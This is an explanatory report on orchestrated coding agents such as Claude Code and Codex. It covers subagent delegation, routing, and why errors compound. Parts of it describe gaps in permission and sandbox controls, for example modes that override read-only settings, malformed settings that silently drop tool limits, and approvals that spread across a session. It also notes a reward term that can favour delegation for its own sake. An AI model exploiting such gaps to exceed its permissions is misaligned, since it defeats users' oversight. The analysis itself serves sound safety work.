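# Coding agents built from an orchestrator and tool modules: how they fail and how they are contained

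## What an orchestrated coding system is

An orchestrated coding system is software that writes and changes programs by dividing the work among several runs of a language model. One run, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts, hands them to other runs and to ordinary programs such as a shell or a test runner, and combines the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both work this way. The pattern is common enough that *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), which classifies software that uses language models, describes coding agents in general as a loop that delegates work to subagents.

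### The parts

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or run a program, and it keeps no memory of its own between calls. Beyond what it learned in training, it works only from its context, the text it is given in each call. Every model has a maximum context length, called the context window, which is measured in tokens (fragments of text, often a short word or part of a longer one). The window has to hold the model's output as well as its input, as Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent by one of its engineers.

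A tool is a function outside the model that it can call, such as a shell, a file editor, a test runner or a web service. Bolin writes that in Codex, the model either answers the user or requests a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. For a tool call, ordinary software runs the command, appends the output to the context and sends the whole context back to the model, which may request another call. The cycle ends when the model answers the user. Developers call this cycle the agent loop, and an agent is a language model running in one.

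One user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls, and their results accumulate in the context. When the window is nearly full, Codex and Claude Code replace the history with a shorter version, which can omit details. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that Claude Code's summary may drop instructions from early in the conversation.

The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop, executes the tool calls and enforces permissions. Evidence on how much it affects performance is mixed. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, needs about 100 lines of Python and a single tool, yet its reported scores on a standard test of bug fixing are in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times its size. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a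 result in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on 50 programming tasks in the harness OpenCode and 12% in Cursor. That is one success against six, too few to make the sixfold ratio reliable, but it is still a reason to be wary of comparing two systems that differ in both harness and number of agents.

Nothing described so far requires more than one agent. In *What makes a harness a harness*, De Macedo (2026) sets four conditions for a harness: a loop, tools, context management, and at least one control that works even if the model ignores its instructions. He treats using several agents as a design choice. A single agent is therefore a complete working system and the natural baseline for judging more elaborate ones.

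The orchestrator is the model, or sometimes a fixed program, that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. (Barbaste and colleagues instead use the word for software that sits above several complete harnesses and drives them.) A subagent is a separate model instance, with its own context, that does one assigned part. Handing over that part is called delegation. In Claude Code, the orchestrator delegates by calling a tool, much as it would call the shell. The text it puts in the call is the brief. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a subagent normally starts with its own standing instructions, the project's instruction file and its list of tools, but not the orchestrator's conversation or tool results. The brief therefore has to include any file path, error message or earlier decision the subagent needs. Only the subagent's last message, the report, goes back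 to the orchestrator. Unlike other subagents, a fork starts with a copy of the orchestrator's whole conversation.

Permission prompts and sandboxes also limit what agents can do. A permission prompt is a request for a person to approve an action before the harness carries it out. In manual mode, Claude Code requests approval before editing files or running shell commands. In auto mode, the starting mode in recent versions, a separate model called an action classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. In a sandbox, the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a process can read, write or reach over the network, regardless of anyone's judgment of a particular command. A sandbox may cover only part of a system. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to Codex's own shell tool, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

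### One task, from request to result

Suppose a user types "The login test fails. Fix it." A single agent could do the whole job in roughly the steps Anthropic's guide lists: run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. An orchestrated system divides the job among its parts.

1. The orchestrator writes a brief for a first subagent: find the code behind the login test, work out why the test fails, change nothing.
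2. The search subagent opens twenty files. It traces the login page to a function that checks whether a session has expired, and reports in three sentences that the function compares a local time with a time in UTC.
3. The orchestrator writes a second brief, this time for an editing subagent, and copies in the file name and the diagnosis.
4. The editing subagent changes two lines. Depending on the settings, the harness shows the user a permission prompt first. The subagent then reports that it has made the fix.
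5. The orchestrator calls the test runner, which runs inside the sandbox and returns a pass. The orchestrator tells the user that the login test now works.

Both vendors ship subagents suited to these parts. Claude Code has Explore, which Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes as a read-only agent for searching code. Codex has an "explorer" for reading and a "worker" for making changes, according to OpenAI's setup guide, *Subagents*.

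The orchestrator and the two subagents each had a separate context, and they exchanged only two briefs and two reports. The orchestrator never read the twenty files. If the search subagent had misread one, the editing subagent would have started from the wrong diagnosis without seeing how the search subagent reached it. The test result is the only information in the chain that does not depend on a model's account of what it did, and it covers only what the test checks.

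*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications* classifies coding agents as systems in which the user controls only the final result and the number of agent calls has no fixed limit. The claim about user control is slightly too strong for Claude Code, whose users can interrupt at any moment or choose to approve each edit, but it fits someone who starts a task and walks away.

### Five topologies

The login task follows one topology, or pattern of who may send messages to whom. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines five topologies.

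A single agent does everything in one loop. It may call any number of tools but exchanges no messages with other agents. In an independent system, several agents work without any contact, and a last step joins their outputs. In Kim and colleagues' version, this step strings the answers together without comparing them. In a centralized system, such as the one in the login task, an orchestrator exchanges messages with each subagent, but the subagents don't message each other. A decentralized system has no orchestrator. Every agent can message every other, and they debate for some rounds until they agree. A hybrid system has an orchestrator and also allows some messages between subagents. Claude Code's agent teams, an experimental feature that is off by default, come close to this. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes a lead that coordinates teammates who share a task list and message each other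 directly.

The topologies differ a good deal in how often they call the model. Here *k* is the most turns of the loop one agent may take, *n* is the number of agents sharing the work, *r* is the number of orchestrator rounds, *d* is the number of debate rounds, and *p* is the number of rounds of messages between peers. Kim and colleagues give the number of calls as orders of growth. The last column shows the number of calls if their formulas are read as exact counts, for three agents with ten turns each, two rounds of orchestration or debate, and one peer round.

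| Topology | Who exchanges messages | Model calls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | No one | *k* | 10 |
| Independent | Each agent with the joining step only | *nk* + 1 | 31 |
| Decentralized | Every agent with every other | *dnk* + 1 | 61 |
| Centralized | The orchestrator with each subagent | *rnk* + *r* | 62 |
| Hybrid | As in centralized, plus some subagents with each other | *rnk* + *r* + *p* | 63 |

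The hybrid figure is the least certain, because Kim and colleagues elsewhere give it as (*r* + *p*)*nk*. That formula counts a peer round as a full round of work for every agent and would give 90 in the example.

More calls cost more, but they don't necessarily take longer, because agents in the same round can run at the same time. The extra calls also complicate comparisons, since a team that beats a single agent may have won only because it got six times as many calls. Kim and colleagues controlled for this in their experiments by holding the total number of turns equal, so each member of a team had fewer turns than an agent working alone.

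### Where the design came from

Systems that passed parts of a job to specialised modules existed before coding agents. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) proposed a router that sent each input to an "expert", which could be another neural network or an ordinary program such as a calculator or a database. The language models of the time lacked current and private information and were poor at arithmetic. GPT-3 got about a quarter of four-digit additions right, while the MRKL system, in which the model only picked out the numbers and the operation for a calculator, got them all right. Toolformer (2023) moved the decision to use a tool into the language model, which was trained, starting from a few demonstrations, to insert tool calls into its own text, as Nowaczyk recounts in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025). In HuggingGPT (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT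 split a request into subtasks with their dependencies, chose a model for each from the Hugging Face library by reading the models' descriptions, had them run, and wrote an answer from the results. ChatGPT was already acting as an orchestrator, although the models it called did fixed tasks, such as detecting objects in a picture, and ran no loop of their own. MetaGPT and ChatDev, also from 2023, were modelled on software companies. MetaGPT gave its agents the roles of product manager, architect and engineer, and ChatDev had role-playing agents work through the stages of development in a chain of chats.

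Commercial coding agents began delegating work in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April 2025. An early edition of its documentation, OpenAI's *Multi-agents*, described work with several agents as experimental and off by default. A later edition described it as on by default, though Codex still started subagents only when a user asked. Osmani (2026) said in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, a March talk for programmers, that six months earlier most developers had still worked with one assistant at a time and that the most productive now ran several at once, but he gave no figures. The source code is firmer evidence of what the products could do, but not of how people used them. In the July 2026 releases that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Claude Code's subagents could start their own subagents, while Aider had none by design and Mini-SWE-Agent also had none.

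### Why developers split the work

The reason vendors emphasize most for using subagents is limited context. *Subagents*, OpenAI's concept guide to the Codex feature, describes how test logs, search notes and error traces bury the user's requirements, and how a model's performance falls as the conversation fills with less relevant material. A subagent can do the work that produces this material in a separate context and send back a summary, as in the login task, where it summarized twenty files in three sentences.

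Splitting a task among subagents can also save time. Anthropic points out that independent subtasks run in parallel finish in the time of the slowest one instead of the sum of all of them. The login task gains no speed this way, because the editing subagent has to wait for the diagnosis. OpenAI recommends parallel agents for reading, testing and summarising, and advises more care when several agents edit code at once, since their changes can conflict.

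Developers also hope to save money by sending easy parts of a task to cheaper models, and both companies let users pick a different model for each subagent. But OpenAI notes that subagents use more tokens than a comparable run with one agent, because each does its own model and tool work. The extra tokens can offset the lower price per token, so it is hard to predict whether a given task will cost less.

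The last common reason is independent checking. Osmani recommends one reviewer for every three or four agents that write code. He says it should be unable to edit and should run after each finished task. The reviewer starts without the writer's long conversation in its context, so it may notice what the writer missed. If both are the same model, though, they may share blind spots. Restricting the reviewer to reading files also keeps it from damaging them by mistake, a benefit Anthropic lists too.

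These arguments come from companies that sell the systems and people who like using them. They are plausible, but Osmani gives no data for the claim that three focused agents consistently beat one generalist given three times as long, and Kim and colleagues measured effects ranging from an 81% gain over a single agent to a 70% loss, depending on the task and the topology. The strongest argument also has a drawback, since a summary that saves the orchestrator from reading twenty files also keeps it from detecting the summary's errors. It remains to be seen whether splitting the work produces better software than one agent with the same budget, what failures it adds to those a single agent already has, and how well human approval, automated review and sandboxes contain them.

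## How orchestrators route work: evidence from source code and documentation

How well a subagent works depends partly on the brief, tools, model and permissions it gets. Developers settle much of this in advance, in code that outsiders can sometimes read and in settings that vendors document. Readers can use these sources to find out things they can't see on the screen, such as whether a reviewing subagent has seen the reasoning it is meant to check, or whether a read-only restriction still applies after the main session changes mode.

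### Eleven systems, read but not run

The broadest evidence comes from Barbaste and colleagues, who studied roughly four million lines of Python, TypeScript and Rust from eleven systems chosen to vary in design philosophy, maturity and market position. Four are the main products of large model developers: Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google) and Mistral Vibe (Mistral). The other seven are open-source projects: OpenHands, Aider, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes, Pi, OpenCode and OpenClaw. Unlike the others, OpenClaw is a personal assistant that passes coding jobs to other agents and has no code editor of its own.

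The researchers chose one version of each system, usually a July 2026 release, and compared them on seven dimensions, including the agent loop, tools, permissions and orchestration. They also had April copies of eight systems, so they could see what changed over a quarter. They didn't run the systems on a shared set of tasks. Claude Code had no official source release, so they used a copy that had circulated publicly since March 2026, which they call the weakest part of the study for reproducibility.

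All eleven systems alternate between calling a model and acting on its output. None builds this loop on a general-purpose agent framework such as LangChain. They find code with text search, file patterns and code parsers, not by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). In nine of the systems, a parent agent can delegate work to subagents and collect their results. This count includes Pi, whose core has no subagents but whose developers supply them as an example extension.

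Some of the similarity between these systems comes from copying. OpenHands adopted the inputs of Claude Code's delegation tool, and according to a comment in Hermes's code, its orchestrator prompt is modelled on OpenClaw's. Barbaste and colleagues report both cases and read the shared hierarchy as strong evidence of convergent evolution. The copying weakens that reading, and it is poor evidence that a design works best.

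The systems share a hierarchy but differ in how many subagents they run at once, how deep delegation can go and which tools a subagent gets. The table leaves out OpenClaw and the two systems without subagents.

| System | How subagents run | Can subagents delegate? | Tools a subagent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | One at a time, while the parent waits | No | Those of one profile, "explore" |
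| Gemini CLI | One at a time within a turn | No | Set in each subagent's definition |
| Hermes | Up to three at once by default | Off by default | Only tools the parent has, minus six |
| OpenCode | In parallel | Off by default, no depth limit once on | Set by permission rules |
| OpenHands | In parallel | Yes | Set in each subagent's definition |
| Codex | In parallel | Yes, with depth tracked | The parent's, then filtered |
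| Claude Code (March) | In parallel | Yes | A list of 16 for background workers |
| Pi (extension) | Up to four at once | Yes, with no depth counter | Set in each subagent's definition |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. Barbaste and colleagues classify Mistral Vibe as sequential but note that its prompt encourages the model to launch several subagents in parallel. Running Mistral Vibe would show whether its subagents run in parallel or one at a time.

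### One delegation, step by step

Claude Code is the best case to study because its documentation is detailed and the March code shows some of its internal workings. Soldani (2026) checked the account in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* against Anthropic's documentation on 12 November 2026. Where the March code and the November documentation disagree, the documentation is the better guide to the current product.

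Take the login task again, at the point where the orchestrator needs someone to find out why the test fails.

The orchestrator starts by choosing a subagent. Each custom subagent in Claude Code is a text file with a name, a description, optional settings and a body of instructions. The orchestrator uses the descriptions to decide when to delegate and to which subagent. The body becomes the subagent's system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of its context). According to Anthropic, the body loads only when the subagent runs, so the orchestrator chooses a subagent by its description without reading the instructions it will follow.

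Descriptions take up space in the orchestrator's context, so Anthropic recommends keeping them short, and Claude Code shows a warning when custom subagents' descriptions total more than 15,000 tokens. But shortening them also removes detail that could distinguish two subagents. If two files in the same project folder declare the same subagent name, Claude Code loads only one, depending on the order in which the file system lists them.

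The orchestrator then writes the brief. If it picks Explore, the built-in search subagent, it also sets a level of thoroughness, from "quick" to "very thorough". Soldani recommends that every brief state the exact question, the sources the subagent may use, the permitted actions, the format of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. He mentions no check in Claude Code that a brief follows this advice. Codex enforces one of these items, the format of the answer, when it starts one subagent for each row of a spreadsheet file. Each subagent must then return its result in the same fixed format.

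Next the harness creates the subagent. It copies less for an ordinary subagent, which starts fresh, than for a fork.

| | Fresh subagent | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation so far | Left out | Copied in full |
| System prompt | From the subagent's definition | The parent's |
| Project instruction file | Loaded, except by Explore, Plan and definitions that opt out | Inherited with the conversation |
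| Tools | The parent's, after several are removed | Exactly the parent's |
| Model | Chosen by an order of precedence | The parent's |

For a fresh subagent, Claude Code uses the first model it finds in this order: the one the orchestrator names in the call, the one in the subagent's definition, the one in an environment variable, and the parent's model. The orchestrator can override the user's choice in the definition unless the user also sets a variable that forces one model on every subagent. A definition can also cap the number of turns. Gemini CLI limits its built-in generalist agent to 20 turns and ten minutes, and Hermes limits each subagent to 50 turns.

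Starting fresh makes a subagent only partly independent of the orchestrator's reasoning. Soldani points out that a fresh reviewer normally reads the same project instructions as the session it checks, uses the same credentials and, by default, runs on the same model. A fork is in a much worse position to review the work because it starts with the whole argument for that work in its context. Claude Code now lets the orchestrator start forks on its own by default, so a user who asks for a second opinion on the login fix could get it from a copy of the conversation that produced the fix. Soldani recommends naming the reviewer with an @-mention, which ensures that particular subagent runs, or adding a rule that forbids forks.

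A Codex subagent can also inherit the full history or only the most recent turns. In both cases, Codex removes tool calls and reasoning but keeps the user's messages and the model's final answers. This saves space, but the subagent receives earlier conclusions without the evidence needed to question them. In the login task, it could inherit the conclusion that the session check is at fault without the error log that led to it.

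Barbaste and colleagues use "context forking" for something broader, which in the March code happens whenever Claude Code starts a subagent. Most of it concerns the harness's own records, which the model never sees:

- Claude Code copies its record of the files the parent has read, so that parent and subagent cannot corrupt each other's version.
- The subagent starts with an empty count of refused permissions and an empty set of earlier tool decisions.
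- Cancelling the parent cancels the subagent, but cancelling the subagent leaves the parent running.
- A subagent in the background cannot change the state of the main application or open permission prompts.

The harness also freezes the parent's system prompt and passes it word for word to forks. Because the text is identical, the provider can reuse its earlier processing, which makes the fork cheaper.

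A subagent starts in the orchestrator's working directory, not in a copy of the project, so two subagents that edit the same file write to the same place on disk. A user can avoid this by giving a subagent its own worktree, a separate working copy managed by the version-control program Git. Claude Code then blocks shell commands that would redirect Git to the main copy.

### What a subagent may do

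A subagent in Claude Code inherits the permission rules of the main conversation. Its definition can also set a permission mode, such as the read-only plan mode, but the parent's mode often takes precedence. According to Soldani, a subagent can't override a parent mode that accepts all edits or skips permission checks. If the parent is in auto mode, the subagent is too, and Claude Code ignores the mode in its definition. Auto mode is the usual starting mode, so if an author relies on the permission mode alone to make a reviewer subagent read-only, the reviewer is not restricted to reading in an ordinary session.

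The list of tools is a firmer restriction. A subagent with only read and search tools cannot write a file in any mode, so Soldani recommends using this list to make a reviewer read-only. The list should also omit the delegation tool, or the reviewer could hand work to a subagent that has more tools.

Small mistakes in a subagent's definition can have large effects. Claude Code ignores a misspelled setting without reporting an error in the session, so a line that reads "permissionmode" instead of "permissionMode" restricts nothing. Someone who tries to forbid only the command that publishes code by adding it to the subagent's list of disallowed tools removes the whole shell, which is stricter than intended but errs on the side of safety. Soldani writes that if a plugin (a bundle of extensions that users install) contains a subagent with a malformed settings block, Claude Code still loads the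 subagent but ignores all of its settings, including the limits on its tools.

In Hermes, a subagent never gets a tool that its parent lacks. Codex passes down the parent's sandbox and its rules on which commands may run. OpenCode passes down the parent's prohibitions but not its other permissions. All three designs are meant to stop an agent from gaining power by delegating. Claude Code mostly works this way too, but on Mac and Linux, for example, a subagent can receive two search tools that the main conversation lacks.

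Claude Code removes some tools from every fresh subagent, including the tool for asking the user a question, even if the subagent's definition lists them. If the brief in the login task didn't specify which of two login pages to search, the search subagent couldn't ask the user. It would have to guess, search both, or report the ambiguity and wait for a new brief.

In the March code, Claude Code denied any action by a background subagent that would have required a permission prompt. By November, it showed the user the prompt in the main session instead, which keeps the subagent from getting stuck. However, Soldani notes that any approval lasting longer than a single action applies to the whole session. Users may easily miss that telling Claude Code to stop asking about a command for one subagent also approves it for the orchestrator.

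Subagents now run in the background by default, so the orchestrator can keep working. By default, up to twenty can run at once, and delegation can go three levels deep. OpenCode and Hermes, like Claude Code, return only a subagent's final text or summary to the orchestrator, though several of the systems save the subagent's full history on disk.

### How the model picks a tool

An orchestrator delegates by making a tool call. In the login task, the orchestrator could have searched the code itself, and it chose between searching and delegating the same way it chooses between any other tools.

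A harness describes each tool to the model with a name, a text description and a schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts and the type of each. The model replies with a tool's name and a set of inputs, and the harness can check them against the schema before anything runs. Hermes also repairs inputs that nearly match, for instance by turning the text "42" into a number. In the March code, Claude Code had 43 tools. Each tool's code specified how to validate its inputs, which permissions it needed, and whether it could safely run alongside other tools. Claude Code treats a tool as unsafe to run alongside others unless its developers have marked it as safe.

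Checking tool calls against a schema catches malformed calls, but not a well-formed call to the wrong tool or a search of the wrong folder. Mini-SWE-Agent's only tool is a shell, so its model doesn't have to choose between tools, but it still has to pick the right command.

Allow and deny lists take effect before the model chooses a tool. In OpenCode, a rule that denies every use of a tool removes it from the list the model sees. This is a much stronger control than a sentence in a prompt. For example, the description of OpenCode's editing tool includes a warning that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues found no code that tracks which files the model has read. The warning may improve the model's behaviour, but nothing enforces it.

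Some tools come from outside the harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard through which separate programs, called servers, can offer tools to an agent. A company might connect one server for its bug tracker and another for its database. Eight of the eleven systems support MCP. Pi's developers reject it and recommend ordinary command-line programs with written instructions. In Claude Code, subagents inherit MCP tools along with the built-in ones unless their definitions specify otherwise.

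With MCP, some of the text that guides routing comes from outside the harness. For example, the developer of a bug-tracker server writes a description without knowing which other tools a user has connected. Hermes scans such descriptions for hidden instructions to the model. An honest description can still mislead the model if it is vague or closely resembles another tool's.

Long lists of tools also fill the context. Claude Code therefore leaves many tools out of the initial prompt and gives the model a search tool to find them. Barbaste and colleagues report that this shortens the initial prompt by about 40%. Codex does the same for MCP tools, ranking them with BM25, a standard search formula that scores each tool by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. If outside tools would take up more than 10% of the context window, Hermes replaces them with three general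 tools for searching, describing and calling them.

Hiding tools behind a search saves space but adds a step that can go wrong. A search that matches words may miss the right tool if the model searches for "ticket" and the tool's description only mentions "issues". If two servers each offer a tool for searching issues, both tools may rank highly, and the model has to choose between them based on small differences in wording. Mistral Vibe puts the server's name in front of each tool's name, which prevents duplicate names but helps the model choose only if the model knows which server holds the right project. The study of the eleven systems included no experiments, so it doesn't show how often models choose wrongly among similar tools. Its recommendation to hide tools behind a search once there are more than about 15 is a rule of thumb.

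### Who decides the route

In the login task, as is usual in Claude Code and Codex, the model decides whether to delegate, to which agents and in what order. This lets the orchestrator change its plan when a report contains something unexpected, but it also makes the route depend on the model and its settings. Codex delegates automatically at its "ultra" level of reasoning effort. Other settings forbid delegation, allow it only on request or encourage it. OpenAI's servers specify which set of delegation tools Codex gives each model, so the company can change how Codex delegates without users installing an update.

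Fixed code can decide the order instead. One mode of Hermes always runs a planner, then several workers in parallel, then a verifier, then an agent that combines the results. Claude Code has a similar feature called dynamic workflows, which Soldani recommends when a job needs dozens or hundreds of agents. A fixed order is easier to predict and test, so some researchers argue that code should control the loop. A fixed order suits tasks whose stages are known beforehand, but it works badly when the verifier finds that the planner misunderstood the request, unless the programmer has included a way to return to the planning stage.

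In most of these products, the model picks the route, but code limits how deep delegation goes, how many subagents run and which tools they have.

A third option is to train the router. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built a router called ParaManager from a language model with four billion parameters. It directs larger models, which solve parts of the problem. ParaManager treats subagents and ordinary tools alike. Each takes a structured input and returns a result with a status code for success, an unreadable call, an execution error or a timeout. In each of up to twelve rounds, the router processes the problem, everything that has happened so far and its remaining budget, then makes up to four calls in parallel or ends the run.

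The router uses the status codes to detect when a call has failed, so that it can correct the call or try another tool. There is no code for a subagent that finishes normally but returns a wrong answer. In the login task, a search subagent that misread the session check would still return "success".

Yuan and colleagues trained the router in two stages, both on mathematics problems. It first imitated 4,470 successful runs, chosen with a preference for those that had recovered from a tool failure. It then practised on 3,742 problems, and the training favoured attempts with a higher total reward:

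*R* = *R*(task) + *R*(format) + *R*(diversity) + *R*(efficiency)

Each term is at most 1. The task term is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The format term is the share of rounds in which the router's output follows the required template. The diversity term gives half a point if the router averages enough calls per round and another half if it uses enough different tools. The efficiency term falls when a run uses too much text or too many expensive tools.

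This formula can reward delegation for its own sake. Suppose one attempt finds the right answer with a few sequential calls to a single tool and misses both diversity thresholds. With perfect format and efficiency, it scores 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3. Another attempt, also with perfect format and efficiency, makes varied parallel calls but gets the answer wrong. It scores 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Yuan and colleagues included the diversity term to encourage exploration and parallel work, and they report that ParaManager outperformed fixed workflows and other orchestration methods. Still, a developer who trained a coding orchestrator this way might well get one that delegates too readily.

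A router can also rely on simple statistics. *ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) describes a system with fixed rules for dividing a question, assigning agents and merging their answers. An optional component chooses agents using an exponential moving average of their past results. After each result *x*, such an average replaces an agent's old score *s* with *αx* + (1 − *α*)*s*, where *α* is between 0 and 1. A larger *α* gives recent results more weight. ORCH tracks accuracy, speed and cost. Its choices are easier to inspect than those of a neural network.

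ORCH needs the right answer to update an agent's accuracy score, though. Zhou and Chan therefore intend the component mainly for benchmarks and settings where feedback arrives later, and they say live use would need a substitute for that answer. In coding, test results are an obvious candidate, but if the search subagent misdiagnoses the login bug and the editing subagent implements the wrong fix as instructed, the failed test doesn't show which subagent's score should drop.

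Of the eleven products, Gemini CLI comes closest to having a statistical router. It uses rules and classifiers to choose which version of Google's Gemini model handles each request, but the agent decides how to divide the task.

The evidence from coding is uneven. In spring 2026, developers of systems in which the model chooses the route reported scores of 77.6% for OpenHands, 72.7% for Claude Code and 69.1% for Codex on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real bug reports. The reported score for Mini-SWE-Agent, which can't delegate, was more than 74%. The systems ran different models in different configurations, so the scores don't show whether delegation helps. As an example of a fixed route, Barbaste and colleagues cite Agentless, which always locates the bug, repairs it and then validates the repair. It was competitive with agent loops on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the test.

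Yuan and colleagues tested ParaManager on mathematics, general knowledge and LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. LiveCodeBench tests whether the router can get code written, but not whether it can coordinate changes to a large existing project. Zhou and Chan tested ORCH on multiple-choice questions. Its gains there are weak evidence about coding, where there is no short list of answers to vote on.

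### How far code and documentation can be trusted

Source code shows what a system can do, but not how often it does it. Barbaste and colleagues write that the systems mostly use parallel subagents to explore code and seldom to write it. Built-in roles such as Explore and "explorer" are consistent with this. But the study examined no runs, so it could not measure how often subagents explore or write code, how often a brief leaves out something important, or how often an orchestrator picks the wrong subagent.

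Some of the code may not be active. The March copy of Claude Code contained instructions that only Anthropic's internal versions used, and Codex's code still includes a subagent role that the program no longer loads. Counting every role and instruction in the files would therefore overstate what users get.

Documentation has a different weakness, since it records what a vendor says its product does. Soldani checked most of his statements against Anthropic's pages and only a few against a running installation, so his agreement with Anthropic is not independent confirmation. The permission rules would be easy to test directly by telling a subagent to take a forbidden action under each parent mode and checking whether it is blocked.

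The products also change quickly. The last part of Claude Code's version number rose by 81 in the 81 days between the versions Soldani checked in August and November. Over the same period, Anthropic added 41 pages to its documentation and removed 29. Codex grew from 621,000 lines of code to about 1.12 million between April and July. Barbaste and colleagues had to revise three observations from their April edition. They now distinguish counts of tools and features, which they expect to go out of date within weeks, from broad structure, which has lasted better so far. Subagents' permission settings also go out of date quickly, although they matter a great deal for safety.

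Most agents are harder to study than these. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which documents 30 agents from public material and correspondence with their developers, found that most developers share little information about safety, evaluations and effects on society. Developers can also replace an open-source agent with a closed one. Gemini CLI's code is public, but in May 2026 Google announced that it would move users to Antigravity CLI, a successor whose source code it has not published.

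## Why splitting a task can add failures: the theoretical arguments

Source code shows which jobs an orchestrator can hand over, but not whether handing them over makes mistakes more likely. There are four main theoretical reasons to expect that it does: errors build up over many steps, briefs and reports leave things out, a model may skip a required step, and permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Each argument rests on assumptions that coding agents only partly meet. Most of the arguments also apply to a single agent, so the important question is how much splitting the task adds to the risk of failure.

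### Errors that compound

Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Longer tasks need much more reliable steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that even at 99% per step, the chance of finishing without an error falls below one half at 69 steps.

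The chance of success is the same whether one agent takes all ten steps or five agents take two each. Splitting the task lowers that chance by adding steps. The login task, for example, needed two briefs and two reports. If four such handovers are added to the ten steps, and each is as likely to fail as any other step, the chance of success falls to 49%.

A checker can more than make up for this. If it catches and repairs 80% of errors, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the ten-step task about 90% of the time. If it catches only 20%, the task succeeds about 66% of the time, only slightly more often than with no checker.

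Shared blind spots alone can account for that difference. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) write the share of errors a checker catches as *q*(1 − *ρ*), where *q* is the share it would catch if its failures were independent of the worker's, and *ρ* is the probability that whatever misled the worker also misleads the checker. With *q* = 0.8 and *ρ* = 0.75, the checker catches 20% of errors.

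Adding more checkers of the same kind catches fewer errors than adding independent ones would. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, points out that the first check removes the errors that are easy to spot, so later checks mostly face errors the checker tends to miss. In Han's example, half the answers are wrong and each check catches 70% of the wrong ones on average. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five of them would be right. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, only 95.3% would be right, so about 20 times as many wrong answers would get through. If the checker can never detect one error in ten, no number of checks raises the share of passing answers that are right above 91%.

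Han tested these formulas only on simulated data, but there is evidence that models share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors coincide more often between accurate models and between models with the same developer or base architecture. Strong models' errors are also harder to catch. Weak models tend to make surface mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, which *Variation in Verification* (2025) identifies as easy for a checker to reject. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) reports that on maths problems, a fixed checker missed a larger share of errors as the worker improved. A developer who upgrades the worker but not the reviewer may therefore get fewer errors in total but have a larger share of them missed by the reviewer.

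Han's remedy is to change the model family or the kind of evidence, for instance by running tests.

The original 60% figure is also less reliable when an agent can run tests. It assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that the model never corrects itself. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) states both assumptions and then finds that they are false of real models. A coding agent whose test fails at step five can go back and fix a mistake from step two. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of such recovery with a probability model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. Each step has a 3% chance of contaminating a clean run and a 5% chance of putting a contaminated one beyond repair. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of cleaning up a contaminated run, about 60%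 survive.

Models don't always recover from their errors, though. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without an outside signal. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, recovered from only 19% of its erroneous steps in tool-use tasks. Larger models may do better, and a test suite gives a clearer signal than most of those tasks did.

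Errors can also make later errors more likely. Wang and colleagues cite SWE-agent, an early coding agent, whose edits with GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that gap may exist because hard edits fail more often anyway. If the failed attempts themselves cause the rest, delegation could help, because a fresh subagent starts without them in its context, but not if the orchestrator copies the wrong diagnosis into the brief.

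Success rates on tasks of different lengths don't show how often agents recover from mistakes. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that agents might have a constant risk of failure per minute of human work, which would mean they recover poorly. He later withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because the risk seemed to fall as tasks went on. But Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that these success rates don't establish a falling risk either. If some tasks are much harder than others, the average risk can appear to fall even when the risk within each task is constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, but drawing conclusions from them still requires strong assumptions.

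### Information lost between agents

The search subagent in the login task read twenty files and reported three sentences. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that such a summary can't improve the best possible answer. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context and *M* a message written from that context. A result called the data processing inequality then gives

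*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The reason is simple. Anyone who holds the full context could write the same message and then do whatever its recipient would have done. The full context is therefore always at least as useful, provided its reader uses it perfectly.

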